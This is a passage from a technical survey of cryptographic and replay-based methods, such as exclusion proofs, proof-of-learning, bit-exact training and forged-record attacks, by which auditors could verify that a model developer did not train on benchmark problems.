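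A transparency log makes this harder to hide. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes the purpose of such a log as preventing anyone from producing a signature and then hiding it. Anyone can search Sigstore's log for the entries under a given public key, and Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes software that alerts people to new entries under their identity. Fernhill could still use a second key that nobody connects with Fernhill. The mathematicians can guard against this by agreeing to accept only a commitment for one specified model that Fernhill announced under its own name before the test. If Fernhill announces 50 commitments, readers can at least discount the score.

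### Tests that already exist

Most benchmarks that developers report are older than the models they test. The MATH problems have been online for years, so a new model's weights can't predate them, and its corpus almost certainly doesn't. A developer could in principle train only on files timestamped before the benchmark came out, perhaps from the Internet Archive, but the model would have no information about later events. Otherwise, the developer has to prove that the corpus doesn't contain the benchmark's items.

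## Proving that a committed corpus contains no benchmark items

For tests older than its corpus, Fernhill has to show that none of the thousand problems is among the ten billion documents under its root. An ordinary Merkle proof shows only that a document is present. To show that a document is absent, Fernhill needs an exclusion proof, which requires arranging the documents so that each has only one possible place, then showing that the absent document's place is empty or holds something else.

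### Sorted trees

The simplest arrangement is to sort the document hashes in numerical order before building the tree. Suppose hashes had three digits and the corpus held five documents, with hashes 105, 230, 388, 517 and 620. Problem 412 has the hash 450. Fernhill gives the verifier 388 and 517 with their Merkle proofs. The left and right turns in each proof show that these are the third and fourth entries. In a sorted list, 450 would have to come between them, and there is no entry there.

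With ten billion documents, one Merkle proof takes 1.1 kilobytes. The proofs for two neighbours take 2.2 kilobytes, and proofs for all thousand problems take 2.2 megabytes. Neighbours usually share most of their path to the root, so sending the shared part only once cuts the total to about 1.1 megabytes.

This works only if the tree is sorted. Fernhill could build the list 105, 230, 388, 517, 620, 450 and still show 388 and 517 side by side. Someone therefore has to check the order of the whole list once. If Fernhill publishes the document hashes, anyone can do this by reading 320 gigabytes and rebuilding the root. Otherwise Fernhill needs a zero-knowledge proof that each entry is larger than the one before, or an auditor whom everyone trusts. In *PoT* (Sun and Zhang, 2023), the auditor is a government agency that checks the training once and endorses the commitment. Writers and artists can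 then ask whether their works are in the training set.

Each answer also reveals the hashes of two other documents. Salting would protect them, but then the mathematicians couldn't work out where problem 412 belongs.

### Sparse trees and accumulators

A sparse Merkle tree needs no sorting check. It has a leaf for each of the 2²⁵⁶ possible SHA-256 hashes, and a document's hash is the address of its leaf, with each bit giving a left or right turn down the tree. Nearly all the leaves are empty, and empty branches of the same height have the same hash, so Fernhill only has to store the branches that contain documents. To show that problem 412 is absent, Fernhill follows the problem's address until it reaches an empty branch. The verifier computes the address independently. Fernhill could still hide the problem at a wrong address, but a proof of training can rule this out by showing that every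 document was read from its correct address.

Sun and Zhang's measurements fit a tree of this kind. They used 50,000 training images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. Proofs that 1,000 images were absent took 7,163 SHA-256 hashes in total and 53 milliseconds to verify. Proofs that 1,000 images were present took 246,158 hashes and 17 seconds to verify, because each path runs through all 256 levels. In a corpus of ten billion documents, the empty branches would start about 18 levels further down, so proofs that the mathematicians' thousand problems are absent would take about 25,000 hashes, or 0.8 megabytes.

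An accumulator replaces the tree with a single number. Fernhill turns each document's hash into a prime number and publishes

A = gᴾ mod N, where P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here p₁ to pₙ are the documents' primes, g is a fixed starting number, and N is a large number whose factors nobody knows. If the prime x for problem 412 is not among the factors of P, Fernhill can find whole numbers a and b such that ax + bP = 1. It sends b and D = gᵃ mod N, and the verifier checks that

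Dˣ × Aᵇ = g mod N

If the problem were in the corpus, Fernhill could pass this check only by extracting a root modulo N, which is infeasible without N's factors. With a 2,048-bit N, the proof is under 300 bytes, however large the corpus. But computing A for ten billion documents takes about 2.6 trillion sequential squarings, or a month at a microsecond each. Each proof takes about another month, so Fernhill would want to cover all thousand problems with a single proof.

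### Zero-knowledge sets

Silvio Micali, Michael Rabin and Joe Kilian devised a structure that reveals only whether the requested item is present. Sharma (2026), in *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, explains how these zero-knowledge sets work. (This is a master's thesis from Delft, by a different Sharma from Liu's co-author.) An item's hash again gives the address of its leaf, but each node v of the tree holds a commitment:

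c = gᵐ × hᵥʳ

The value m is a hash of the node's two children, and r is a random number that hides m. For nodes on the path to a real document, Fernhill chooses hᵥ without learning which power of g it equals, so it can't open c to a different m. For nodes just outside these paths, Fernhill sets hᵥ = gᵉ and remembers e, which lets it open the commitment to any other value m′ by using r′ = r + (m − m′)/e.

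When the mathematicians ask about problem 412, Fernhill opens the real nodes until it reaches a flexible one. From there it makes up the rest of the path, ending in an empty leaf. The verifier can't tell where the made-up part begins, so the answer reveals nothing about other documents or how many there are. To prove that a document is present, Fernhill has to use binding nodes all the way down, so it can't prove the same document both present and absent. If a proof of training requires a proof of presence for each example, Fernhill can't train on a problem it has proved absent.

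In Sharma's implementation, a proof for one item is 20 kilobytes and takes 4.5 milliseconds. The tree needs about 20 kilobytes of memory per entry. For Fernhill's corpus, that comes to about 205 terabytes, more than three times the size of the text.

Sharma combines these sets with a proof of training for two simple models, linear and logistic regression. In Sharma's example, a bank suspects a financial technology company of training on stolen customer records. The bank commits to its records before training. The company commits to its training data and proves every training step, and an auditor checks each training record against the bank's set without seeing the data. In tests on public credit card data, with up to 23 features per customer, the protocol identified every record taken from the bank and flagged no others. Proving a step took about three seconds, and checking it took about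 half a second.

The company commits to its data by column for the training proof and by row for the comparison with the bank's set, but the protocol doesn't require it to prove that both commitments contain the same data. A dishonest company could train on the bank's records and, for the comparison, submit rows that include none of them. Sharma calls closing this gap the highest priority for future work.

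### Proving the result of any audit

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* presents ZkAudit, a system that lets a verifier ask more general questions. Once Fernhill has committed to its data and proved that it trained the weights on that data, the verifier sends Fernhill a function F. Fernhill runs F privately on the data and weights, then publishes the output with a zero-knowledge proof that it is correct. The mathematicians could ask how many documents contain problem 412 and get back zero with a proof.

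The cost depends on F. In ZkAudit's copyright audit, F extracts features from every training image and checks that none is too similar to a rights holder's work. Auditing 1,020 photographs of flowers cost $108. That is about ten cents per image, or five minutes of machine time at the researchers' cloud price of $1.286 an hour. An audit of the same training set's demographic make-up would cost the same.

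The researchers also audited a film recommendation system. To check whether it was suppressing a film, they estimated the film's rank from a random sample of other films. An estimate within five percentage points cost $0.42, and one within a single point cost $10.59. They also tested how the system would have behaved with different inputs or settings, which required two proofs of training and cost $8,456.

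Sampling keeps the ranking audit cheap, but it can't show that a benchmark item is absent, because a sample of 600 documents would almost certainly miss the one page that contains problem 412. The copyright audit examines every item, and at ten cents each, checking Fernhill's ten billion documents would cost a billion dollars, more than eight times the highest estimate of the cost of training Llama 3.1 405B. The verifier also needs separate evidence that Fernhill prepared the data correctly before committing to it.

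### Searching inside documents

Text searches can take much less computation because they don't need a neural network. They are also necessary, since exclusion proofs for whole documents miss most copies. If a benchmark problem appears on a forum page, the hash of the page is unrelated to the hash of the problem.

The fast hash that Liu and Sharma record for every short run, or window, of tokens makes it possible to search inside documents. It is called a rolling hash. For a window of L tokens, d₁ to d_L, it is

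H = d₁aᴸ⁻¹ + d₂aᴸ⁻² + … + d_L mod p

where a is a fixed number and p a large prime. To move along by one token, the program removes the first term, multiplies by a and adds the new token. Take a = 10, p = 97 and a window of three. The tokens 3, 1, 4 give 314 mod 97, which is 23. If the next token is 1, the program computes (23 − 3 × 100) × 10 + 1 mod 97 and gets 44, the same as 141 mod 97.

Identical windows always have identical hashes, so if none of a problem's hashes matches a hash from the corpus, no run of L tokens from the problem appears there. Chance matches between hashes can cause only false alarms. Liu and Sharma designed their training records to support this check even when the developer releases the weights but keeps the training data private. With the 32-token windows in their sample code, a typical 280-token problem has 249 windows, and eight well-placed word changes can alter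 all of them.

Developers' own filters work in a similar way, usually on n-grams, which are runs of n words. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) follows the method used for GPT-3, which looks for shared runs of 13 words. It then repeats the scan with other rules, including the 80% near-duplicate criterion used for Llama 2. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes a filter that uses runs of 8 to 13 words. Shorter runs catch more copies but also flag more text that was not copied. For example, "Find the smallest positive integer n such that" is eight words long and could begin hundreds of unrelated problems.

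A developer doesn't have to show that there is no overlap. *The Lexical Imprint* flags every test item that shares a 13-word run with the corpus and rescores the models without them. In one corpus, this removed 163 items and hardly changed the result. Fernhill could likewise prove which of the thousand problems overlap with its corpus and report its score on the rest.

To prove such a scan in zero knowledge, Fernhill could sort the hashes of the mathematicians' 249,000 windows and show that the hash of every window in its corpus falls between two adjacent ones. Proof systems break a computation into small equations called constraints, and proving time grows with their number. Comparing two 64-bit numbers takes about 64 constraints, so checking each window's hash against both neighbors would take roughly 150 in all. A corpus of 15.6 trillion tokens would need 2.3 × 10¹⁵ constraints. If a machine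 could prove a million constraints per second at ZkAudit's hourly price, the scan would cost about $840,000, or around one percent of what it cost to train Llama 3.1 405B.

Fernhill would also have to prove that the scanned text is the text committed under its root. SHA-256 takes about 25,000 constraints for every 64 bytes, which adds about $9 million at the same proving speed. Hash functions designed for zero-knowledge proofs need only a few hundred constraints for the same amount of text, so Fernhill should choose one of these when it first commits. All these prices are estimates that depend on the assumed proving speed.

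The next benchmark would require another scan. Fernhill could avoid this by building a sorted tree of all its windows and proving once that none is missing. It could then give exclusion proofs for any later benchmark.

### Reworded items

None of these searches compares meaning. Suppose problem 412 reads "Find the sum of all positive divisors of 360." The exercise "Add up every whole number that divides 504" shares no two consecutive words with it, but the same method solves both. *MultiSynt/MT* warns that translated benchmark items can also evade overlap filters and still raise scores.

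Yang and colleagues (2023) and Riddell and colleagues (2024) found such copies in widely used corpora and showed that the copies raise scores on the original items. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) ran a larger search, covering all the post-training data and 1% of the pretraining data of Olmo 3, a language model with public training data. They counted a training example as a duplicate if learning to solve it was enough to solve the test item. They found duplicates for 76% of the problems in the CodeForces programming test and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks.

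The researchers then ran published decontamination filters on the pairs they had found. GPT-3's 13-word rule removed 6.1% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.1% of the MBPP ones. No single filter removed more than 6.5%, and all of them together removed 10.9% and 0.6%, respectively. An exact exclusion proof would have missed nearly all of these duplicates.

To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 further on copies of half the items in each of three benchmarks, with step-by-step solutions written by another model, and then tested it on both halves. MuSR tests reasoning about stories, and ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles. The table gives accuracy in percent, first on the half with copies in the training data and then on the other half.

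| Benchmark | Before | After exact copies | After reworded copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 / 87.3 | 85.8 / 86.2 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 39.2 / 36.2 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 |

Reworded copies helped about as much as exact ones on MuSR but made little difference on ZebraLogic. In a more realistic test, the researchers mixed four reworded copies of each of 125 MuSR items, 500 in all, into 10,000 training examples. After ten passes through this data, three models scored 13 to 17 points higher on those items than models trained without the copies. They also scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 items, which had no copies in the data, though for Olmo 3 part of this gap arose because the model trained without copies got worse. Still, training on some items of a benchmark can raise scores on the rest, and a proof that the corpus excludes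 the rest would not reveal this.

The contaminated models Schaeffer and colleagues trained gained nothing on reworded problems, but they were far smaller than the models Spiesberger and colleagues used, which had at least seven billion parameters. The larger models may be better at learning a method that carries over.

Exact checks can still catch serious mistakes. Spiesberger and colleagues found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test in one of Olmo 3's post-training datasets, even though the developers had filtered their data. The developers have since fixed the error, but they would have found it sooner if they had tried to produce exclusion proofs based on text overlap.

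### Proving a similarity search

To find reworded copies, Spiesberger and colleagues used an embedding model, which converts texts with similar meanings into nearby vectors (lists of numbers). For each test item, they found the closest training examples and had a language model judge whether these were duplicates.

Parts of such a search can already be proved in zero knowledge. *Atlas* (Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the provider commits to an index that links each vector to others nearby. A search follows these links towards the query. Proving one search took 0.8 seconds with a million vectors and 2.0 seconds with 100 million. At two seconds each, proving the searches for the mathematicians' thousand problems would take 33 minutes.

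But the proof shows only that Fernhill searched its index correctly. The search is approximate and can miss the closest vector. In Atlas's tests, it found that vector more than 90% of the time at practical settings, which is good for a search engine but not reliable enough to prove that an item is absent. Avramov and colleagues also don't prove that the index is well formed. Fernhill could include the vector for a reworded problem 412 but leave out every link to it, and the search would never reach it.

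Comparing each benchmark problem with every vector would resolve both difficulties. In *V3DB*, Qiu, Qu and colleagues (2026) rejected this as impractical and instead proved that a search through a few clusters of vectors was done correctly. With ten billion vectors of 960 numbers each, the longest vectors Atlas was tested on, a full comparison would take about 10¹³ multiplications per benchmark problem.

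Fernhill would also have to prove that it computed the vectors correctly, which neither system does. Spiesberger and colleagues needed two days on eight H100 chips to embed 260 gigabytes of text. At that rate, 62 terabytes would take about 3,800 chip-days, and proving the computation would take far longer. ZkAudit's copyright audit proves both the feature computation and the comparison with every item, but only for 1,020 images.

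Even a complete search would not settle what counts as a copy. Among the closest matches that Spiesberger and colleagues examined, with similarity above 0.8 on a scale where 1 means the same direction, only 60% to 85% were duplicates. Training on close matches that weren't duplicates did not substantially improve scores. Fernhill would therefore need to prove the judging model's outputs too. For simple tasks, it may be unable to show that there are no copies. One MBPP task asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of Python code probably contains several such functions.

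### Public and secret benchmarks

If the benchmark is public, the mathematicians can compute the hashes of their problems and ask Fernhill for exclusion proofs. Fernhill can tell which problems they are checking, but this does no harm once it has committed to its corpus.

Some benchmarks keep their test items secret to prevent contamination. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for language models, publishes only sample items and a leaderboard. To use ZkAudit, its makers would have to give the developer a function that contains the test items. The similarity systems also reveal the query to the provider.

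Sending rolling hashes instead would reveal the items. The change from one hash to the next depends on only two tokens, the one leaving the window and the one entering it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, Fernhill could try every possible leaving token and see which one gives a valid entering token. Repeating this along the sequence would recover the whole problem. A secure hash of a long problem is much harder to reverse, but matching such hashes finds only exact copies.

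Sharma's protocol is closer to what the mathematicians need, because the private set belongs to the data owner. The mathematicians could take the bank's place, commit to their problems, and have an auditor check that each of Fernhill's documents is absent from their set. At 4.5 milliseconds and 20 kilobytes per document, checking ten billion documents would take 520 days on one core and require 200 terabytes of proofs. This check, too, would catch only exact copies.

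It is easier to wait until the test is retired. The mathematicians can timestamp a hash of the test, keep the problems secret until then, and publish them afterward. Fernhill can then give exclusion proofs against the root it published before training. While the test is still in use, the mathematicians have to run it without showing it to Fernhill. If the model is available only through Fernhill's website, every question passes through the company's servers and could end up in its next corpus.

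## Checking a training record by rerunning parts of it

Fernhill can now prove that problem 412 is absent from its corpus, but the mathematicians still don't know whether the model was trained on that corpus. A verifier could check by retraining the model from the same starting weights on the same batches and comparing the results. For a model like Llama 3.1 405B this would cost at least another $60 million, so a verifier would rather rerun a few short stretches. Even if the training record is accurate, a rerun rarely produces exactly the same weights, so the verifier has to decide how large a difference to accept.

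### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, introduced this kind of check. During training the developer keeps:

- a copy of the weights every k steps;
- a list of the examples in each batch;
- a hash of each batch's data;
- the settings for each step, such as the learning rate.

Most developers save checkpoints anyway, so training doesn't change. The developer encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, then signs and publishes it. The developer can hold back the data until the verifier asks for particular batches, because the hashes prevent it from substituting others. Fernhill could add Merkle proofs that the examples in those batches belong to the corpus it committed to in January.

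The verifier first checks the starting weights. Fresh weights are drawn at random from a known distribution, so the verifier can run a statistical test of whether each layer's weights fit that distribution. In the experiments, a small image model, ResNet-20, failed this test after seven training steps on average, and the larger ResNet-50 failed after one. A developer therefore can't easily pass off a partly trained model as a fresh one. If training began from an earlier model, that model needs its own training record.

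For every epoch, or pass through the data, the verifier then measures how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints and picks the Q largest moves. It loads the checkpoint before each of these moves, reruns the k steps on the listed batches, and measures the distance between its result and the next recorded checkpoint. The record fails if any of these distances exceeds a tolerance, δ.

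Rerunning the steps that changed the weights most catches someone who steals a finished model, trains a fresh one for a short time, and splices the stolen weights onto the end of the record. The splice is a jump far larger than any real training step. With 390 steps per epoch, a verifier who picked one random step per epoch would have only a 1 in 390 chance of finding it.

Jia and colleagues trained their models for 200 epochs, or 78,000 steps. With checkpoints every 12 steps and one check per epoch, the verifier would rerun 2,400 steps, about 3% of the total. It would see far more than 3% of the data, though. The expected share is

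1 − (1 − Qk/S)ᴱ

where S is the number of steps per epoch and E the number of epochs. Over 200 epochs this comes to 99.8%. For a language model that reads its corpus once, it would be about 3%.

### The tolerance and its formula

To choose δ, Jia and colleagues define the normalized reproduction error:

‖ε‖ = max d(Wₜ₊ₖ, W′ₜ₊ₖ) / d_ref

Here Wₜ₊ₖ is a recorded checkpoint, W′ₜ₊ₖ is the verifier's version of it, and d is the distance between them. The maximum runs over all replayed stretches. The reference distance, d_ref, is the distance between the final weights of two models trained independently on the same data, with different starting weights and batch orders. The error is near 0 when the replay almost matches the record, and near 1 when it ends up about as far from it as an independently trained model would be.

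Suppose a model has two weights. The record gives (0.52, −1.10) and the verifier gets (0.55, −1.06), so the distance between them is √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. Two independently trained models end at (0.50, −1.10) and (1.70, 0.50), a distance of 2. If no other stretch has a larger error, the normalized error is 0.05 / 2 = 0.025. The tolerance has to be well below 2, and it has to be above 0.05 so that the verifier doesn't reject honest work.

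When Jia and colleagues replayed ResNet-20's training one step at a time, the normalized error was 0.001. When they repeated the whole run from the same starting weights with the same batches, it was 0.955, which means the second model was almost as far from the first as a separately trained one would have been. The software's deterministic mode reduced the error to 0.569, but it slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. It didn't help for ResNet-50. The verifier therefore has to replay training in short stretches, starting each one from a recorded checkpoint.

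### Proving work and proving data

Jia and colleagues mainly wanted to settle disputes over who owns a model. Suppose someone steals Fernhill's weights and claims to have trained them. Fernhill has the checkpoints and the batch order, which the thief has to invent. The scheme works if inventing a record takes at least as much computation as training the model. A thief who repeats the whole training run could produce a valid record, but would have gained nothing from the theft. Jia and colleagues conjecture that working backwards from the stolen weights always takes at least as much computation as training.

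In a dispute over contamination, Fernhill is the party under suspicion. It has already done the training, and it controls every random choice. Secretly including the mathematicians' thousand problems would take almost no extra compute. A scheme that only has to stop cheating that takes less compute than training therefore doesn't cover this case. Checking the largest weight updates may not help either, since a batch that contains benchmark problems need not change the weights more than any other batch.

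### Why two honest runs differ

Computers round the result of nearly every calculation, so the order of additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

A graphics chip splits a long sum among thousands of threads, and different chips split it differently, which can change how the result is rounded. Some operations add the partial results in whatever order the threads finish, so even a single chip can give two answers. Libraries often contain several programs, or kernels, for the same operation and may choose one by timing them, so the choice can vary between runs. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists other reasons results can differ. Some hardware computes a × b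 + c with one rounding and some with two. Apple's graphics chips treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. The same random seed produces different random numbers on different platforms.

The number of chips also affects the results, because it changes how the sums are divided. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-8B-Base, an eight-billion-parameter language model, on four chips instead of two. This changed 18 times as many of the model's predicted tokens in a 4-bit number format as in the usual 16-bit format. PyTorch, the software most researchers use for training, has a deterministic mode, but its guarantee covers only one release on one platform, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026).

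### What fits inside the tolerance

In the two-weight example, suppose the verifier sets δ at 0.1 to allow for slower or older chips. Fernhill could then move the weights by an extra 0.05 in each stretch without failing the check. Forty such shifts in the same direction would cover the distance between two unrelated models, if later training didn't undo them. Researchers have since forged records by exploiting this slack.

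The slack grows as checkpoints get further apart, because honest errors have longer to build up. *OVIG* reports a test of this in which the attacker altered the gradients to push the model towards chosen wrong answers, as strongly as the tolerance allowed. The table shows the percentage of target predictions that changed when the verifier compared weights by distance.

| Steps between checkpoints | BERT-large | Qwen3-4B | ResNet-152 |
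|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 60 |
| 10 | 4 | 5 | 100 |
| 100 | 5 | 13 | 100 |
| 400 | 11 | 31 | 100 |
| 2,000 | 11 | 100 | 100 |

The attacker targeted the predictions each model was already closest to changing, which made the attack easy. But a developer who wants a few more correct answers on a benchmark could also look for easy cases.

### Making the runs agree

The verifier would not need to tolerate small differences in the weights if both runs gave exactly the same ones. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, get identical weights by training in 64-bit arithmetic and rounding to 32 bits after each layer. Differences between chips usually affect only the last few digits, which the rounding removes.

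Values near a rounding boundary are the exception. If both parties round to one decimal place, and the developer's chip gives 0.1499 where the auditor's gives 0.1501, the developer gets 0.1 and the auditor 0.2. The developer therefore logs which way it rounded, and the auditor corrects its own result to match. But copying the direction would create a mismatch if the two chips gave 0.1999 and 0.2001, since both round to 0.2, one upwards and the other downwards. For values this close to a rounded number, the developer logs "ignore".

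Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50 (23 million parameters) from scratch and fine-tuned GPT-2 (117 million) on Shakespeare, using three types of NVIDIA chip. Every pairing of developer and auditor ended with identical weights. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The auditor needed to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step, but nobody could predict which, so the developer had to log every value. The compressed log took up about 20 megabytes per step for GPT-2 and 96 for ResNet-50. Over the 78,000 steps of the ResNet-50 run, the log adds up to about 7.5 terabytes, while the model itself fits in 100 megabytes.

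The auditor also needs the data, random seeds and settings, and has to repeat the whole run. A dishonest developer could falsify the log, but only to choose between neighbouring values while training on the declared data. Srivastava and colleagues argue that it couldn't plant arbitrary behaviour this way, though they leave a full analysis to later work. They also leave open how to extend the method to training spread over many machines.

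### Narrowing a dispute

Once honest runs agree exactly, the developer and the auditor can compare hashes instead of weights. In Srivastava and colleagues' scheme, each builds a Merkle tree over the hashes of its checkpoints. If the roots match, the audit is over. If they don't, the two sides work down the tree, at each level following the branch that contains their first disagreement, until they reach the first checkpoint on which they differ. With a checkpoint at each of the ResNet-50 run's 78,000 steps, this takes about 17 comparisons. A judge then reruns the single step from the previous checkpoint, on which both sides agree, to see who was right.

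*Verde* (2025), from the company Gensyn, extends the search to the operations within a training step. The parties look for the first operation, such as one matrix multiplication, where they agree on the inputs but not on the output. The referee recomputes only that operation. The client hires several trainers to do the same job and gets the right result if at least one of them is honest. Gensyn warns that the trainers must be unlikely to collude or to suffer the same fault, as they might if they all rent from one data centre.

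These procedures leave the judge little work, but someone else must first repeat the entire run. The mathematicians wouldn't have the resources to do that, and Fernhill would have to give its whole corpus to whoever did.

### Making cheating unprofitable

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, accept that some cheating will go undetected and try to make it lose money on average. Suppose a client pays $120 for a training job that costs $100 and has 100 stages. A trainer who skips one stage saves $1. If the verifier reruns three random stages, it catches the cheating 3% of the time, and the trainer loses the $120 payment. The trainer therefore loses an average of $3.60 to save $1. Skipping more stages saves more but also makes discovery more likely.

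In this scheme, the verifier's extra work, as a fraction of the training work, shrinks as training gets longer. For E epochs, it is at most on the order of (log E)/E, or 1/E if the trainer also posts a deposit about as large as the payment. The trainer sends the verifier a short record for each epoch and a few full copies of the weights, instead of one copy per epoch. Zhao and colleagues remove most of the tolerance by assigning the random seeds, so that the trainer can't pick convenient ones. Because different machines still round differently, they suggest using high precision and a tolerance too small to help a trainer cheat.

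The scheme also discourages verifiers from skipping their checks. If nearly every trainer is honest, a verifier can report that all is well without looking, so the scheme hides flags in the work and pays verifiers for finding them.

Fernhill wouldn't save any computing by training on the test. It would gain a better score, and the penalty has to outweigh that. *OVIG* gives a condition that includes such private gains:

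(p − f)(R + L) > (C_honest − C_cheat) + (1 − p)V

Here p is the chance of catching a cheat, f the chance of rejecting honest work, R the payment, L the penalty, C the cost of each way of training, and V the value of cheating undetected. Fernhill has no client, so R is zero, and honest and dishonest training cost about the same. Suppose the better score is worth $10 million, and the audit has a 5% chance of catching a cheat and a 0.5% chance of rejecting honest work. The penalty would have to exceed 0.95 × $10 million / 0.045, or about $211 million.

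### Comparing gradients

*OVIG* keeps a tolerance but applies it to gradients. To set the limits, someone first trains honestly for a short time and replays that training on ten types of chip, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD. For every number in the gradient, they record the largest difference between chips. They then summarize these differences as percentiles and multiply the percentiles by three for safety.

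In an audit, the verifier replays a randomly chosen stretch of training and computes two gradients on the same batch, one at its own endpoint and one at the developer's. The differences between the two gradients have to stay within the limit at every percentile. Percentiles make it easier to spot a large change in a few numbers among millions of small changes, which a single distance can hide.

The tests covered Qwen3-4B, BERT-large, ResNet-152 and the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. Before the safety factor, the limits rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest steps on each model. The check caught every trainer that skipped a tenth of a batch, reused an old gradient, lowered the precision or altered the input data. For the language models, the alteration was a single token. On Qwen3-4B, with checkpoints at every step, changing that token raised the differences to about 700 times the limit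 on average, which is encouraging for detecting benchmark problems secretly added to the training data. The attack in the table above changed no predictions under this check, even with 2,000 steps between checkpoints.

When five verifiers each replayed 5% of a run that fine-tuned 24.9 million of Qwen3-4B's parameters, total computation rose by 14.3%. For a million steps, the developer would need to keep about 46 gigabytes of evidence, compared with about 90 terabytes if it saved every step. The verifiers need the starting model, the dataset, the seeds and settings, and the weights and optimizer state at both ends of each audited stretch. The protocol makes the dataset public and requires a majority of the verifiers to be honest. Nobody has shown that the limits hold for a full pretraining run, and the protocol deliberately accepts changes small enough to stay within them.

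### Bit-exact training in 2025 and 2026

When Jia and colleagues wrote, replaying a large run exactly on different hardware seemed infeasible. Donaghy and colleagues, also at Gensyn, have since trained OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, in a way that lets anyone replay any step and get exactly the same bits. Training on 400 billion tokens took about 28 days on 48 H100 chips. An auditor can check the training on a single NVIDIA chip, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer.

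To make reruns match exactly, the team fixed the order of every sum, including those that combine results from different machines. They also banned fused multiply-add, which computes a × b + c with a single rounding, and replaced numbers very close to zero with zero everywhere. Each random number depended only on the seed and its position in the sequence. The order of the data depended on the seed and the list of files, regardless of how many chips took part. The run restarted from earlier checkpoints several times, and the team checked that the hashes of the repeated steps matched.

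Each step has a published hash, and a full checkpoint is saved every 100 steps. At the speeds Donaghy and colleagues report, one H100 would need about 15 minutes to replay a typical step and about 2.4 years to replay the whole run. They propose dividing the steps among many volunteers. Their claim that the final hash proves the model was trained exactly as declared holds only once someone has checked every step.

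Training was about five times slower than with standard optimized software on the same chips, and hashing added about six seconds to a typical step of 28 seconds. The 8-bit arithmetic used to limit the slowdown left the model slightly worse at predicting text than a 16-bit version.

Rhyner and colleagues found a method that takes less computation, at least for 4-bit training. Numbers with so few bits have short products, which the chip can usually add up without rounding, so the order of addition doesn't matter. Their system, CertiSum, quickly tests whether a sum was exact and recomputes it if not. For operations where the test would seldom succeed, it goes straight to slower, exact methods. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base for 200 steps on AMD and NVIDIA chips and got identical results. Across three models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, exactness added 12% to 60% to the time per step for larger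 inputs, but training was still faster than in their ordinary 16-bit setup. It remains to be seen whether these results hold over a full run, which takes tens of thousands of steps or more.

Developers have their own reasons to want repeatable training. *OpGuard*, by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, describes using bit-for-bit comparison to find bugs in production runs, in work with the Chinese company ByteDance. *DASH* (2026) reports that deterministic training is increasingly standard in industry, although it can reduce the speed of attention, a central operation, by up to 37.9%. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, the training software for DeepSeek-V4, a leading Chinese model, is deterministic from end to end.

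Most of these systems offer weaker guarantees than OPEN-1B. In Rhyner and colleagues' comparison, NVIDIA's Megatron Core software adds only 2% to training time, but its results are reproducible only on the same type of chip in the same arrangement. To replay one step of a run like Llama 3.1 405B's this way, a verifier would need access to 16,384 chips, so it would probably have to work inside the developer's data centre. With exact replay, even one extra benchmark problem in the training data would almost certainly change the next checkpoint's hash, but the verifier would discover this only by rerunning that part of the training.

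## Forged training records and defences against them

Jia and colleagues' check replays the largest weight changes and accepts small differences. It relies on the assumption that nobody can forge a convincing record with less work than training takes, but other researchers found a counterexample the same year. The forgers they consider are mostly thieves who have a finished model and want to claim they trained it, but Fernhill could use the same gaps.

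### Chosen starting weights

The verifier tests whether the first checkpoint looks like fresh random weights. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, passed this test with a first checkpoint unusually close to the stolen model. Their forger drew genuine random numbers but chose which weight received which number. The test measures only the overall spread of the values, which rearranging them doesn't change. A closer start leaves less distance to cover, so each later step can be small and inconspicuous. Zhang and colleagues measured this trick only as part of a larger attack that also altered the training data.

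### Data altered to steer the updates

A replay tests whether the recorded batch leads from one checkpoint to the next. Zhang and colleagues picked the checkpoints first and then altered the images to fit them, with changes too small to see. In their simplest attempt, a single altered batch had to move the model all the way to the stolen weights. On CIFAR-10, this attempt had a reproduction error of 0.28, compared with 0.03 for an honest record. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, explain why the attempt was unlikely to work. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 whole numbers between 0 and 255, while an update to the ResNet-20 model changes about 270,000 weights, so altered images can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible updates.

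In the attacks that succeeded, the forger placed neighbouring checkpoints closer together than the tolerance and altered the images until they produced almost no gradient. The replay then stayed close to the first checkpoint, which was already within the tolerance of the second. On CIFAR-10, forged records of 1,000 to 4,000 steps had smaller errors than an honest record of 78,000 steps and took less time to produce. The attack also worked when the forger and the honest trainer used separate halves of the dataset, so a verifier couldn't detect it by looking for altered copies of the honest trainer's images.

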